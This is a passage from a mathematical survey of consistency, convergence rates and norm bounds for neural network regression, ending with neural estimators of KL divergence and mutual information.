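The proofs multiply these values by constants that the conditions leave out, so the values are not error bounds, and 2.1 does not mean that the fit is bad. The condition can be used to compare rates of growth. With $k=n^{1/2}$, for instance, it allows $V=n^{1/10}$ but excludes $V=n^{1/8}$, for which the expression grows like $\log n$.

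Even that comparison is of little use for a single data set, because the condition does not restrict the constant factor. At a million observations, $V=5.6$ fits both the excluded schedule $n^{1/8}$ and the permitted schedule $1.41\,n^{1/10}$.

### How far the conditions are from necessary

The theorems show that their growth conditions are sufficient for consistency, but not that faster growth leads to inconsistency. Shen and colleagues call theirs a sufficient condition.

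In fact the limit on the number of neurons can be dropped entirely if the responses are bounded. The Rademacher bound based on half-spaces does not contain $k$. For squared loss it limits the expected largest excess of risk over average loss to

$$8V^2\sqrt{\frac{2(d+1)\log\frac{en}{d+1}+2\log2}{n}} .$$

This bound tends to zero whenever $V^4\log n/n$ does, even if the network has $n^2$ neurons. That is enough for the consistency proof, because the only other sampling error to control is that of a single function chosen in advance. With one input and $V=n^{1/10}$, the bound is 0.96 at a million observations, 0.15 at a billion and 0.02 at $10^{12}$. These values include all constants, unlike those in the table.

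Some limit on the growth of the bounds is still needed. Suppose there is one input variable, the true function is zero, and the noise is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A network with $n-1$ very steep neurons can step up or down between neighbouring observations, and each step needs an outer weight of size at most 2. With $V=2n$ and a large enough $M$, such a network comes arbitrarily close to every response. The best fit then reproduces the noise, and its squared distance from the true function stays close to 1.

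With this many neurons and fixed inputs, a version of the Rademacher argument gives consistency if $V$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n/\log n}$, but the fit can fail when $V=2n$. At a million observations, $\sqrt{n/\log n}$ is about 270 and $2n$ is 2 million. The three theorems don't cover the range between them. If the number of neurons is small relative to $n$, even a very large $V$ need not do harm.

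### Simulations

Shen and colleagues tested their theorem on simulated data with one input. They drew the inputs from a standard normal distribution and added normal noise with standard deviation 0.7, so the noise variance is 0.49. The three true functions were a network with two neurons, a smooth combination of a sine and a cosine, and a function with a kink at zero:

$$f_0(x)=\begin{cases}-2x & x\le0\\ \sqrt x\,\big(x-\tfrac14\big) & x>0.\end{cases}$$

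They set $k=n^{1/4}$ and $V=10\,n^{1/4}$. Rounded down, $k$ gives between 2 and 6 neurons, while $V$ rises from about 27 to 67. They ran the fitting procedure for 20,000 steps. If the outer weights satisfied the limit, a step moved them to reduce the average loss. Otherwise, it reduced the sum of their absolute values. The inner weights followed ordinary gradient descent with no limit.

The table gives the squared distance from the truth at the sample inputs, and its last column gives the average loss for the function with the kink.

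| $n$ | Network | Sine and cosine | Kink | Average loss, kink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.620 | 1.124 |
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.320 | 0.920 |
| 200 | 0.0061 | 0.011 | 0.251 | 0.786 |
| 500 | 0.0082 | 0.012 | 0.326 | 0.769 |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.489 |
| 2,000 | 0.0029 | 0.0097 | 0.017 | 0.515 |

The errors fall overall, as consistency predicts, but all three rise between 200 and 500 observations. Shen and colleagues attribute this rise to the increase from three neurons to four, but the extra neuron seems unlikely to be the main reason. It raises the number of weights only from 10 to 13. In linear regression, the expected squared error is $\tau^2$ times the number of weights divided by $n$. By that rule of thumb, the error should have halved, from about 0.025 to 0.013.

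For the function with the kink, the average loss suggests that the problem is the search instead. A network that fits the noise has an average loss below the noise variance of 0.49. At 500 observations the loss is 0.769, so the network is missing part of the signal. Four neurons can represent any function that three can, and with five neurons the error drops to 0.030. The most natural explanation is that the search did not find the best four-neuron fit in 20,000 steps, although the table gives only one figure per setting and no measure of the spread between samples.

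The simulations are also weak evidence about the growth condition. With this schedule, $kV^2\log(kV)/n$ is about 160 at 50 observations and 91 at 2,000, and it does not fall below 1 until $n$ is nearly $10^{13}$, long after the errors became small. The expression with $V^4$ grows without limit, so the schedule also violates the conditions of White and of Lugosi and Zeger. The simulations did not compare other values of $V$ or unbounded weights, so we cannot tell whether the bound made any difference, and it may have made none with at most six neurons.

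A second set of simulations concerns the distribution of the error. Shen and colleagues prove that

$$\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\hat f(x_i)-f_0(x_i)\big)$$

converges to a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Among other conditions, this requires much slower growth, with $kV\log(kV)$ small relative to $n^{1/4}$. There is a lower limit on the growth of $V$ as well, because the proof cuts off noise terms larger than $V$ and the part that it discards must be negligible.

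The simulations used $k=n^{1/8}$, $V=10\,n^{1/10}$ and noise with variance 1, with 200 repetitions each for samples of 50 to 500. Neither of two standard tests rejected normality in any setting, and the smallest p-value was 0.095.

This agreement has a simple explanation that doesn't depend on a good fit. The network includes a constant $\alpha_0$. If the limit $V$ is not binding, the average loss can be at its minimum only if its derivative with respect to $\alpha_0$ is zero, which means that the residuals $y_i-\hat f(x_i)$ add up to zero. It follows that

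$$\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\hat f(x_i)-f_0(x_i)\big)=\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i .$$

With normal noise, the statistic is then exactly normal at every sample size, however badly the network fits. Up to 200 observations, $n^{1/8}$ is below 2, so the networks may have had only one neuron. Such a network can only rise or only fall, so it could not follow the function with the kink, which does both. Yet the p-values are almost the same for all three functions. At 200 observations, the Shapiro–Wilk test gives 0.940, 0.944 and 0.944.

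The theorem therefore describes the average of the fitted function over the sample and does not give a confidence interval for $f_0$ at a particular input. Shen and colleagues suggest using it to test whether $f_0$ equals a given function, but note that such a test may have little power because different functions can have the same average.

### Dependent data

In a time series, neighbouring observations carry overlapping information, so $n$ observations are worth fewer than $n$ independent ones. White's 1990 paper also covers this case. If the dependence between distant observations fades exponentially with the time between them, he requires

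$$\frac{kV^2\log(kV)}{\sqrt n}\longrightarrow0 .$$

The schedule $k=n^{1/2}$, $V=n^{1/10}$ fails this condition. With the same $V$, the number of neurons would have to grow more slowly than $n^{0.3}$.

A technique called blocking gives a weaker requirement. It applies to stationary data, whose distribution does not change over time, and uses the mixing coefficient $\beta(a)$. This coefficient measures how strongly observations at least $a$ steps after a given time depend on those up to that time.

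1. Cut the series into consecutive blocks of length $a$ and set aside every second block. The remaining blocks are $a$ steps apart.

2. Replace the remaining blocks by independent blocks with the same distributions. If there are $m$ of them, this changes the probability of any event by at most $m\,\beta(a)$.

3. Apply the uniform law to the $m$ independent block averages, and repeat the argument for the blocks that were set aside.

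Suppose $\beta(a)=e^{-a}$ and there are a million observations. Blocks of length 28 leave about 18,000 blocks in each half, and the replacement changes probabilities by only about $10^{-8}$. In general, blocks of length proportional to $\log n$ are enough when the dependence fades exponentially, so the growth condition for bounded responses becomes

$$\frac{kV^4\log(kV)\log n}{n}\longrightarrow0 .$$

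The schedule satisfies this in the limit, but at a million observations, replacing $n$ with the number of blocks raises the expression with $V^4$ from 2.1 to about 117.

The observations need not all have the same distribution. With fixed inputs, for example, each response has its own mean. One can define the risk as the expected loss averaged over the sample, and the argument still works if $f_0$ is the same for every observation. Brown (2024), in *Estimation and Inference with Deep Neural Networks Under Dependent Data*, proves two general results for sieve estimates that apply directly to deep networks. One gives rates of convergence in probability for nonstationary data.

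### Deep ReLU networks

Fabozzi and colleagues prove consistency for ReLU networks with several hidden layers, under assumptions close to those of Shen and colleagues. The inputs are fixed, the true function is continuous, and the noise terms are independent with the same finite variance. The number of layers stays fixed as the sample grows. To prove asymptotic normality, they replace continuity with a stronger smoothness assumption. They note that the results extend to other continuous activation functions, such as the exponential linear unit, as long as the weights are bounded.

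They present the proof that an exact minimiser exists as an advantage over work by Farrell, Liang and Misra, which is more general in other respects but does not prove existence. The advantage is small if the aim is only to prove consistency.

Limiting each weight separately is costly in a deep ReLU network because the limit on the outputs grows with the width. Consider two hidden layers of $W$ neurons, inputs between 0 and 1, and weights between $-b$ and $b$. For large $W$, the outputs can reach about $b^3W^2(d+1)$, and the network has about $W^2$ weights. If this output limit takes the place of $V$ in the argument for fixed inputs, the growth condition becomes, for fixed $d$,

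$$\frac{b^6\,W^6\log(bW)}{n}\longrightarrow0 .$$

Even if $b$ never changes, the width must grow more slowly than $n^{1/6}$, which is 10 when $n$ is a million. The earlier example with outputs of up to 1,111 (ten inputs, $W=10$ and $b=1$) has 231 weights. Multiplying 231 by the squared output limit and dividing by a million gives about 285, even without the logarithm.

Cutting off the outputs at $\pm5$ reduces this figure to 0.006. The limit on the weights then matters only through the logarithm of the covering number, and the width can grow almost as fast as $\sqrt n$.

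## What bounded weights can approximate, and the resulting rates of convergence

A growth condition guarantees that the error tends to zero but does not determine how fast. The rate depends on how closely networks within the bound can approximate the true function. This closeness depends on whether the bound limits each weight separately or the weights as a whole.

### Limits on each weight and limits on their total

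Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1990 that, for several broad classes of activation functions, networks with one hidden layer remain universal approximators even when every weight must stay below a fixed limit. Extra neurons make up for the limit. For example, the earlier approximation of $x^2$ by two sigmoid neurons with $h=0.1$ needs outer weights of about 1,040 and a constant of about $-439$. Replacing each neuron with 1,040 copies with outer weight 1, and the constant with about 880 neurons whose inner weights are zero, gives a network of about 3,000 neurons with no weight above 1.4 in absolute value and the same error of 0.0008.

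Depth achieves the same thing with fewer neurons. If two ReLU neurons both output a positive number $z$, each neuron in the next layer can output their sum, $2z$, using weights of 1. Ten layers of two neurons can therefore multiply a positive input by 1,024. In 2020 Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved that deep ReLU networks with every weight between $-1$ and 1, and most weights equal to zero, reach the fastest possible rate of convergence up to logarithmic factors.

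Neither device avoids a limit on the total size of the weights. Splitting a neuron into copies leaves the sum of the absolute outer weights unchanged, so the network still cannot closely approximate the sine with ten waves when $V=5$. The doubling layers have a norm product of 1,024 when each layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one of its neurons.

Jiao, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks with applications to regression*, limit this kind of product to $K$. They include the constants in the sums and count each hidden layer as at least 1. The slope of such a network never exceeds $K$, but the limit also excludes some functions with a smaller slope. The simplest is $|x|$, which has slope 1 but needs $K\ge2$. In a network with one hidden layer, a neuron with inner weight $w$ and outer weight $a$ changes the slope by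 at most $|aw|$. The slope of $|x|$ jumps by 2 at zero, so these products must add up to at least 2. Jiao and colleagues cite a result of Huster and colleagues that deeper networks also need $K\ge2$ to represent $|x|$.

### Barron's balance

For networks with one hidden layer, Barron found a class of targets for which a fixed limit on the outer weights is enough. He writes the target as a superposition of waves and measures its Fourier content,

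$$C=\int |\omega|_1\,|\hat f_0(\omega)|\,d\omega ,$$

where $|\hat f_0(\omega)|$ is the strength of the wave with frequencies $\omega=(\omega_1,\dots,\omega_d)$ and $|\omega|_1$ is the sum of their absolute values. Suppose the inputs lie between $-1$ and 1.

1. A wave with frequencies $\omega$ depends on the input only through the number $\omega^\top x$, which lies between $-|\omega|_1$ and $|\omega|_1$. A wave of strength 1 has slope at most 1 in this number, so it moves up and down by at most $2|\omega|_1$ in total. Apart from a constant, it is a blend of steps whose outer weights add up to at most $2|\omega|_1$ in absolute value.

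2. Adding up all the waves gives a blend of steps with total outer weight at most $2C$.

3. Maurey's sampling argument then yields a network of $k$ steps with a squared error of at most $4C^2/k$.

4. Steep sigmoids can replace the steps. An inner bound $M$ of order $\sqrt k\log k$ keeps the additional error small enough not to change the order of the bound.

The estimation error is of order $\log N/n$ for bounded responses, and the log covering number is about $kd\log n$. Up to constants, the squared error is therefore at most

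$$\frac{C^2}{k}+\frac{kd\log n}{n} .$$

The two terms are equal when $k=C\sqrt{n/(d\log n)}$, and the bound is then $2C\sqrt{d\log n/n}$. With the constants set to one, $C=5$, $d=10$ and a million observations, this gives about 425 neurons and a bound of about 0.12. Only the number of neurons and $M$ have to grow with the sample. The bound on the outer weights can stay at $2C$ if $C$ is known.

The rate is about $n^{-1/2}$ for any number of inputs $d$, but $d also affects $C$. Barron shows that $C$ is finite for functions with $\lfloor d/2\rfloor+2$ continuous derivatives. This condition becomes more restrictive as $d$ grows, and with ten inputs it requires seven derivatives. Even with a single input, $C$ can be too large for the bound to help. The sine with ten waves has $C=20\pi$, or about 63. At a million observations the bound is 0.47, only slightly below the squared error of 0.5 from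 predicting zero everywhere.

### A norm bound as the only control

Barron's bound gets worse as neurons are added beyond the optimum. If a norm bound $K$ is the only limit on the class, the network can have any width.

Results of this kind usually describe the target by its smoothness $s=r+\beta$, where $r$ is a whole number and $0<\beta\le1$. The target's derivatives up to order $r$ must be at most 1 in absolute value, and those of order $r$ may differ between two inputs by at most the distance between them raised to the power $\beta$. For $s=1$, the function and its slope are therefore at most 1 in absolute value. Charles Stone showed in 1982 that the minimax rate, the fastest worst-case rate any estimator can reach, is $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$ for the squared error.

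Jiao and colleagues approximate such a target on the cube $[0,1]^d$ by local polynomials. They take the target's Taylor polynomial at each point of a grid with spacing $1/N$, then blend neighbouring polynomials using tent-shaped functions that fall from 1 to 0 over a distance of $1/N$. The error is of order $N^{-s}$. The tent-shaped functions have slope $N$, and the last layer adds up about $N^d$ terms, so the norm product is of order $N^{d+1}$. In terms of $K$, the error is of order $K^{-s/(d+1)}$.

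The polynomials require multiplication, which one can build from squares because

$$xy=2\Big[\Big(\frac{x+y}2\Big)^2-\Big(\frac x2\Big)^2-\Big(\frac y2\Big)^2\Big].$$

The usual way to approximate $x^2$ with few neurons is to compose a sawtooth function with itself. Ten compositions give an error of about $2.4\times10^{-7}$, but the norm product that Jiao and colleagues calculate is about 627 in this case and grows exponentially with the number of compositions. They instead use a single wide layer whose neurons switch on at evenly spaced points. Its norm product is 3 at any width, but it needs 1,448 neurons for the same error.

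The estimation error is of order $K/\sqrt n$, from the Rademacher bound for norm products. Setting it equal to the squared approximation error,

$$K^{-2s/(d+1)}=\frac{K}{\sqrt n},\qquad\text{gives}\qquad K=n^{\frac{d+1}{2(2s+d+1)}}$$

and a squared error of order $n^{-s/(2s+d+1)}$, up to a factor of $\log n$. For four inputs and $s=1$, this is $n^{-1/7}$, against a minimax rate of $n^{-1/3}$. To cut the error to a tenth, one needs ten million times as much data at the first rate and a thousand times as much at the second.

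Jiao and colleagues also use the Rademacher bound to show how much room there is for a better construction. A simplified version of the argument puts a bump of height about $N^{-s}$ in each of $N^d$ cells, pointing up or down. Every such pattern is a function of smoothness $s$. If the networks could approximate all patterns to within half the height of a bump, they could match any list of signs at the $N^d$ centres, and their Rademacher complexity there would be at least of order $N^{-s}$. But for networks with $L$ layers the complexity is at most of order $K\sqrt L/N^{d/2}$. For $s<d/2$ the two statements contradict each other once $N$ is large enough, and the worst approximation error is therefore at least of order

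$$(K\sqrt L)^{-2s/(d-2s)} .$$

With four inputs, $s=1$ and a fixed number of layers, the lower bound on the approximation error is of order $K^{-1}$, while the construction achieves $K^{-1/5}$. If some construction reached the lower bound, the same balance with $K/\sqrt n$ would give $K=n^{1/6}$ and a squared error of $n^{-1/3}$, so the slow rate may come from the construction rather than the norm bound.

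### Shallow networks that reach the minimax rate

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, close the gap completely when $s<(d+3)/2$. They limit

$$\sum_{j=1}^k|a_j|\,\|w_j\|_2\le K ,$$

where $a_j$ is the outer weight of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ lists its inner weights, including the constant. Their earlier paper, *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU$^k$ neural networks* (2023), had already improved the approximation error to order

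$$K^{-2s/(d+3-2s)} ,$$

provided there are enough neurons. With four inputs and $s=1$ this is $K^{-2/5}$, the square of what the deep construction achieves. Deep networks can achieve it too, because a layer that simply passes on its positive inputs has norm 1 and leaves the product unchanged. Combined with an estimation error of $K/\sqrt n$, it gives a squared error of order $n^{-2/9}$ in this example.

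The step from there to $n^{-1/3}$ comes from the estimation error. As in the sharper argument for bounded responses, the proof concentrates on functions that the fit might plausibly select. Yang and Zhou show that functions within a distance $\delta$ of each other can match the noise only to order

$$\frac{\delta^{3/(d+3)}K^{d/(d+3)}}{\sqrt n},$$

up to logarithmic factors and whatever the width. For $\delta=K$ this is the old bound, and for small $\delta$ it is much lower. The estimation error is the value of $\delta^2$ at which this expression equals $\delta^2$, which is

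$$n^{-\frac{d+3}{2d+3}}K^{\frac{2d}{2d+3}} .$$

Balancing the new estimation error against the squared approximation error gives $K=n^{(d+3-2s)/(2d+4s)}$ and the minimax rate, apart from a factor of $\log n$. In the example, $K=n^{5/12}$, or about 316 at a million observations. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new estimation error is then about 0.01 and the old one about 0.32. The network needs at least about $n^{2/3}$ neurons, 10,000 in this case, and any larger number also works.

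The theorem assumes that the responses are bounded and that the fitted network's outputs are cut off at the same bound. Yang and Zhou prove the same rates for a fit that replaces the limit with a penalty, either the sum above or half the sum of all squared weights. The two penalties give the same fitted functions because ReLU neurons can be rescaled.

Targets with $s>(d+3)/2$ belong, after rescaling, to what Yang and Zhou call the variation space, the set of functions that an infinitely wide network can represent with a finite value of the sum. For these targets $K$ can stay constant, and the squared error is of order $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$ up to a factor of $\log n$. This is the minimax rate for the variation space, but it does not improve for smoother targets. With four inputs, the threshold is 3.5 and the rate is $n^{-7/11}$, even at $s=6$, where the minimax rate is $n^{-3/4}$.

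### Other norms, structured targets and derivatives

The choice of norm strongly affects the rates. Huang and colleagues bound the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, and in a wide construction the width increases every factor in that product. For four inputs and $s=1$, their theorem gives a rate of only $n^{-1/17}$. They state that this is slower than the minimax rate and that they do not know whether it is the best possible under this constraint.

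| Four inputs, $s=1$ | Growth of $K$ | Squared error | Extra data for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | $n^{15/34}$ | $n^{-1/17}$ | $10^{17}$ times |
| Jiao and colleagues | $n^{5/14}$ | $n^{-1/7}$ | $10^7$ times |
| *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU$^k$ neural networks* | $n^{5/18}$ | $n^{-2/9}$ | 32,000 times |
| Yang and Zhou | $n^{5/12}$ | $n^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times |

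The table leaves out logarithmic factors, and the values of $K$ refer to different norms.

The main theorem of Huang and colleagues covers target functions built from simpler ones. Suppose a function of 1,024 inputs combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one value remains after ten rounds. If each pairwise function has $s=1$, the theorem gives a rate of $n^{-1/62}$, compared with $n^{-1/11{,}779}$ without this structure. The exponent depends on the number of inputs to each component, here two, and on the number of rounds. The rate is still much slower than the $n^{-1/2}$ that bounds based on the number of weights achieve for the same structure.

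*Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* contains a version of Jiao and colleagues' upper bound for networks with randomly drawn weights.

Some applications, such as solving differential equations, require the network to approximate the target's derivatives as well. Li and Yang (2026), in *Error bounds in Sobolev norms for approximations with norm constrained ReLU*, prove rates for this. The largest error in the function and its first derivatives is of order $K^{-(s-1)/(d+1)}$ for deep networks. For shallow ones it is of order $K^{-2(s-1)/(d+3-2s)}$ when $s$ is a whole number between 2 and the threshold $(d+3)/2$. Compared with the rates for approximating the function alone, $s-1$ replaces $s$ in the numerator, which halves both exponents when there are four inputs and $s=2$. The bound for shallow networks is better wherever both apply, and whether deep networks can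 do better than their current bound is an open problem.

### Deep networks with a fixed norm bound

In all these results a larger norm or a larger width reduces the approximation error, but additional depth does not. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, attribute part of the difficulty to the way in which norm products are calculated. Their example is the function

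$$Z(x)=\tfrac12-\max(0,x-\tfrac12)-\max(0,\tfrac12-x)$$

on $[0,1]$, which rises from 0 to $\frac12$ with slope 1 and falls back to 0. Its values lie between 0 and $\frac12$, where $Z(x)=x$, so applying $Z$ again changes nothing. A chain of $m$ copies still computes $Z$, with slope at most 1 in absolute value. But the two weight matrices in each copy have spectral norm $\sqrt2$, and the norm product of the chain is $2^m$. For ten copies it is 1,024.

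The product is too large because the two neurons in $Z$ are exact opposites. One is active only to the right of $\frac12$ and the other only to the left, so at most one of them affects the slope at any input. Shi and colleagues define a split spectral norm product that takes this into account. For each weight matrix, they take the largest spectral norm among the submatrices that include no two exactly opposite neurons from the layer itself and no two from the layer before. They then multiply these norms over the layers. The split product is 1 for $Z$ and for any chain of copies. It is an upper bound on the slope of every ReLU network, but different weights for the same function can give different values.

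With this norm, a deep network can approximate $x^2$ while keeping the norm product small. In the classical construction, composing $m$ sawtooth functions gives an ordinary spectral norm product of $(6\sqrt2)^m$, nearly two billion for $m=10$. Shi and colleagues divide the sawtooth with slope $2^i$ by $2^i$, so that each has slope 1. To get from one sawtooth to the next, the network scales its values up, applies a sawtooth and scales them down again, and the scaling factors cancel in the product. A network with $D$ layers of at most three neurons then approximates $x^2$ to within $2^{-D}$, with a split product of at most $\sqrt{2e}$, or about 2.3.

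Blending the local polynomials also increases the norm. In the construction of Jiao and colleagues, the tents have slope $N$ and there are about $N^d$ terms, so the norm is of order $N^{d+1}$. Shi and colleagues approximate the product of each tent and its polynomial term as a single function. A term of degree $r$ is at most $N^{-r}$ where its tent is positive, which reduces the norm to order $N^{d+1-r}$. If $r\ge d+1$, the norm no longer grows with $N$.

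Terms of degree zero have no such factor. For these, the network starts from the target's values on a coarse grid and adds corrections on finer grids, halving the spacing each time. Each correction is as large as the interpolation error on the previous grid, which is small for a smooth target. With one input and $s\le2$, the correction at spacing $2^{-j}$ consists of about $2^j$ tents with slopes of order $2^{-j(s-1)}$. The sum of the squared slopes is of order $2^{j(3-2s)}$, which shrinks as $j$ increases exactly when $s>\frac32$. The condition $s>d/2+1$ in the general theorem probably comes from this. Terms of degree 1 to $d$ need both techniques.

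For $s>d/2+1$, the theorem gives an error of order $D^{-s/d}$ for networks whose depth is of order $D\log D$. The width and the split product are bounded by constants independent of $D$, so increasing the depth alone can make the error arbitrarily small.

However, the constants are enormous. For the terms of degree 1 to $d$, the proof's explicit bound on the split product is about 138 for one input and more than $\exp(10^{12})$ for two. A better construction might greatly reduce this bound, and Yang and Zhou's shallow networks already need only a fixed norm if $s>(d+3)/2$.

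### The penalised estimator

To estimate the target, Shi and colleagues minimise

$$R_n(f)+\lambda_n\,\rho(f)$$

over all ReLU networks of a given width and depth, where $\rho$ is the split product. The width is fixed, the depth grows like $n^{d/(2s+d)}$ up to logarithmic factors, and the penalty $\lambda_n$ shrinks like

$$n^{-\frac{2s}{2s+d}}(\log en)^{\frac{4s}{2s+d}} .$$

If the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution and $s>d/2+1$, the expected squared error is of the same order as $\lambda_n$, which is the minimax rate apart from the logarithmic factor. For four inputs and $s=6$, the rate improves from Yang and Zhou's $n^{-7/11}$ to $n^{-3/4}$, but the larger logarithmic factor cancels most of this gain in practice. With a million observations and constants set to one, Yang and Zhou's bound is about 0.0021 and the new bound is about 0.0018.

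The expected split product of the fitted network also stays bounded, even though the penalty tends to zero. The fitted network's penalised loss is at most that of the approximating network from the theorem. The approximating network's excess loss over the true function is at most of order $\lambda_n$, as is its penalty. The noise also contributes at most this order. Therefore $\lambda_n\rho(\hat f)$ is at most of order $\lambda_n$, and dividing by $\lambda_n$ gives the bound.

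The norm plays a different role in this theorem than in Yang and Zhou's work. The number of weights, which is proportional to the depth and smaller than the sample size, controls the estimation error, and the norm affects the covering number only through a logarithm. The norm mainly limits how much the output changes when the input changes. For instance, shifting each new input by up to $\eta$ increases the expected worst-case squared error by at most a constant times $\eta^2$. But the proof compares the fit with a network whose penalty is $\lambda_n$ times its split product, so with the constants as they stand, the error bound for two or more inputs is useless at any sample size anyone could collect.

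The simulations are more encouraging. Shi and colleagues fitted networks with eight neurons per layer and two to ten hidden layers to samples of 500 to 2,000 observations, with and without the penalty. They set aside a fifth of each sample to choose the depth and $\lambda$. The three targets were a repeated composition of simple functions, a product of cosines and a sum of sines, each with one or two inputs. The table shows averages over 100 samples of 500 observations at the highest noise level (a standard deviation of 0.4). Sensitivity is the largest change in output per unit change in input, measured over a fine grid.

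| Target | Inputs | Squared error, no penalty | Squared error, penalty | Sensitivity, no penalty | Sensitivity, penalty | Sensitivity, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 1 | 0.0110 | 0.0113 | 34.3 | 15.2 | 12.6 |
| Composition | 2 | 0.0412 | 0.0344 | 25.0 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Cosines | 1 | 0.0057 | 0.0058 | 14.2 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Cosines | 2 | 0.0540 | 0.0461 | 31.7 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Sines | 1 | 0.0055 | 0.0045 | 13.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
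| Sines | 2 | 0.0124 | 0.0091 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

At this sample size, the penalty reduced the sensitivity by 31% to 75% in all 24 combinations of target, number of inputs and noise level. The penalised fit was more accurate in all 12 cases with two inputs, but less accurate in 10 of the 12 with one input, usually by a small margin. For the sum of sines with two inputs, the penalised fit was flatter than the true function at every noise level.

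These results support penalising a norm, but they give little evidence about the split product in particular. In a network without exactly opposite neurons, the split product equals the ordinary product of spectral norms, and training from random starting weights will almost never produce exact opposites. The penalty therefore probably acted as a penalty on the ordinary product. The simulations also did not include a simpler penalty, such as the sum of squared weights. Choosing $\lambda$ on held-out data is sensible in practice, but the theorem does not cover it, because the depth and penalty in the theorem depend on the unknown smoothness.

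### When the bound has to grow

All the norms above limit a network's slope, but a very rough target, one with $s<1$, can be infinitely steep. If a function with slope at most $K$ is within $e$ of $\sqrt x$ at every point of $[0,1]$, then comparing its values at $0$ and at $1/(4K^2)$ shows that $e\ge1/(8K)$, so $K$ has to grow for the error to vanish. With $K=10$, the error is at least 0.0125 at some input, whatever the network's width and depth.

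Shallow ReLU networks need a bound $K$ that grows for all classes with $s<(d+3)/2$, because Yang and Zhou's approximation rate is the best possible in $K$. If the constants in that rate are one, then with four inputs and $s=1$, a worst-case error of 0.1 requires $K$ to be about 316, and an error of 0.01 requires about 100,000.

For deep networks, the lower bound of Jiao and colleagues requires $K\sqrt L$ to grow when $s<d/2$, where $L$ is the number of layers. In the same example, an error of 0.01 requires $K\sqrt L$ to be about 100. A network could meet this requirement with $K=100$ and a few layers, or with $K=2$ and 2,500 layers. No construction described here approximates such rough targets by adding layers while keeping the norm fixed. With four inputs, Shi and colleagues' theorem starts at $s=3$, so for $s$ between 1 and 3 it remains unclear whether depth can replace a growing norm.

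Above the thresholds, $K$ can stay constant if it is large enough for the target. Letting $K$ grow slowly removes the need to know how large, but moderately increases the estimation error. In Yang and Zhou's bound, this error is proportional to $K^{2d/(2d+3)}$, apart from a logarithm. If $K=\log n$, the class contains close approximations to a target of norm 10 once $n$ reaches about 22,000. For a target of norm 1 with four inputs and a million observations, the estimation error is about seven times as large with $K=\log n$ as with $K=1$.

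## Neural estimators of divergence and mutual information

When researchers use a network to estimate how much two distributions differ, a single neuron with unrestricted weights can make the objective infinite on a finite sample. In regression, by contrast, the average loss cannot fall below zero, and a small network can often work without a bound on its weights.

The most common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ with densities $p$ and $q$, it is

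$$D(\mu\|\nu)=\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\log\frac{p(X)}{q(X)}\Big].$$

The divergence is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $\mu$ gives positive probability to a region where $\nu$ has none. The divergence of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time from a fair coin is 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

Mutual information measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. It is the KL divergence of their joint distribution from the one they would have if they were independent. Two normal variables with correlation $\rho$ have mutual information $-\frac12\log(1-\rho^2)$, which is 0.83 for $\rho=0.9$. For twenty independent pairs with this correlation, the total is 16.6.

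### Divergence as a maximum over functions

The KL divergence has a variational form, which turns it into the solution of an optimisation problem:

$$D(\mu\|\nu)=\sup_f\;\mathbb E_\mu[f(X)]-\mathbb E_\nu[e^{f(Y)}-1].$$

This follows from maximising separately at each point $x$. The value $t=f(x)$ contributes $p\,t-q(e^t-1)$, which is largest at $t=\log(p/q)$, where it equals $p\log(p/q)-p+q$. Since both densities integrate to 1, integrating this maximum gives $D(\mu\|\nu)$. The best function is the log density ratio, $f^*=\log(p/q)$.

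A neural estimator takes a sample $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from $\mu$ and a sample $y_1,\dots,y_n$ from $\nu$, and maximises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_i)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(e^{f(y_i)}-1\big)$$

over a class of networks. For mutual information, the first sample consists of observed pairs, and shuffling one of the two variables gives the second.

### Without a bound, the objective can be infinite

If the distributions are continuous, the two samples share no point. A function can then equal $t$ on the first sample and $-t$ on the second, which makes the objective $t+1-e^{-t}$. This value grows without limit as $t$ increases, even if $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the same distribution, so that the true divergence is zero.

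A single neuron can be enough to make the objective unbounded. With one input variable, this happens if the largest of all $2n$ observations comes from the first sample. A very steep neuron placed just below that observation, with outer weight $c$, gives an objective of about $c/n$, which grows without limit as $c$ increases. The same construction works if the smallest observation comes from the first sample, so when $\mu=\nu$, one unrestricted neuron makes the objective unbounded in about three cases out of four. With several inputs, one neuron can do this whenever at least one point of the first sample lies outside the convex hull of the second.

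If the outputs lie between $-V$ and $V$, the objective is at most

$$V+1-e^{-V}.$$

For $V=5$ this is 5.99. A network with enough neurons can reach this value even when the true divergence is zero, so bounding the outputs keeps the estimate finite but doesn't make it accurate. As in regression, accuracy also requires a uniform law of large numbers.

The exponential makes the uniform law harder to satisfy. Since $e^f$ can be as large as $e^V$, a direct argument gives a bound of order $e^V/\sqrt n$ on the typical error of its sample average. With $V=\frac14\log n$, this bound is $n^{-1/4}$, or 0.1 for 10,000 observations, before accounting for the size of the class. At that sample size $V$ is 2.3, so the network can represent density ratios between 0.1 and 10. With 100 million observations, the range is from 0.01 to 100 and the bound is 0.01. If $V=\frac12\log n$, the bound does not shrink,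 whereas in regression $V$ could grow like a power of $n$.

### The first consistency proof

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced an estimator known as MINE. It uses an older variational form due to Donsker and Varadhan,

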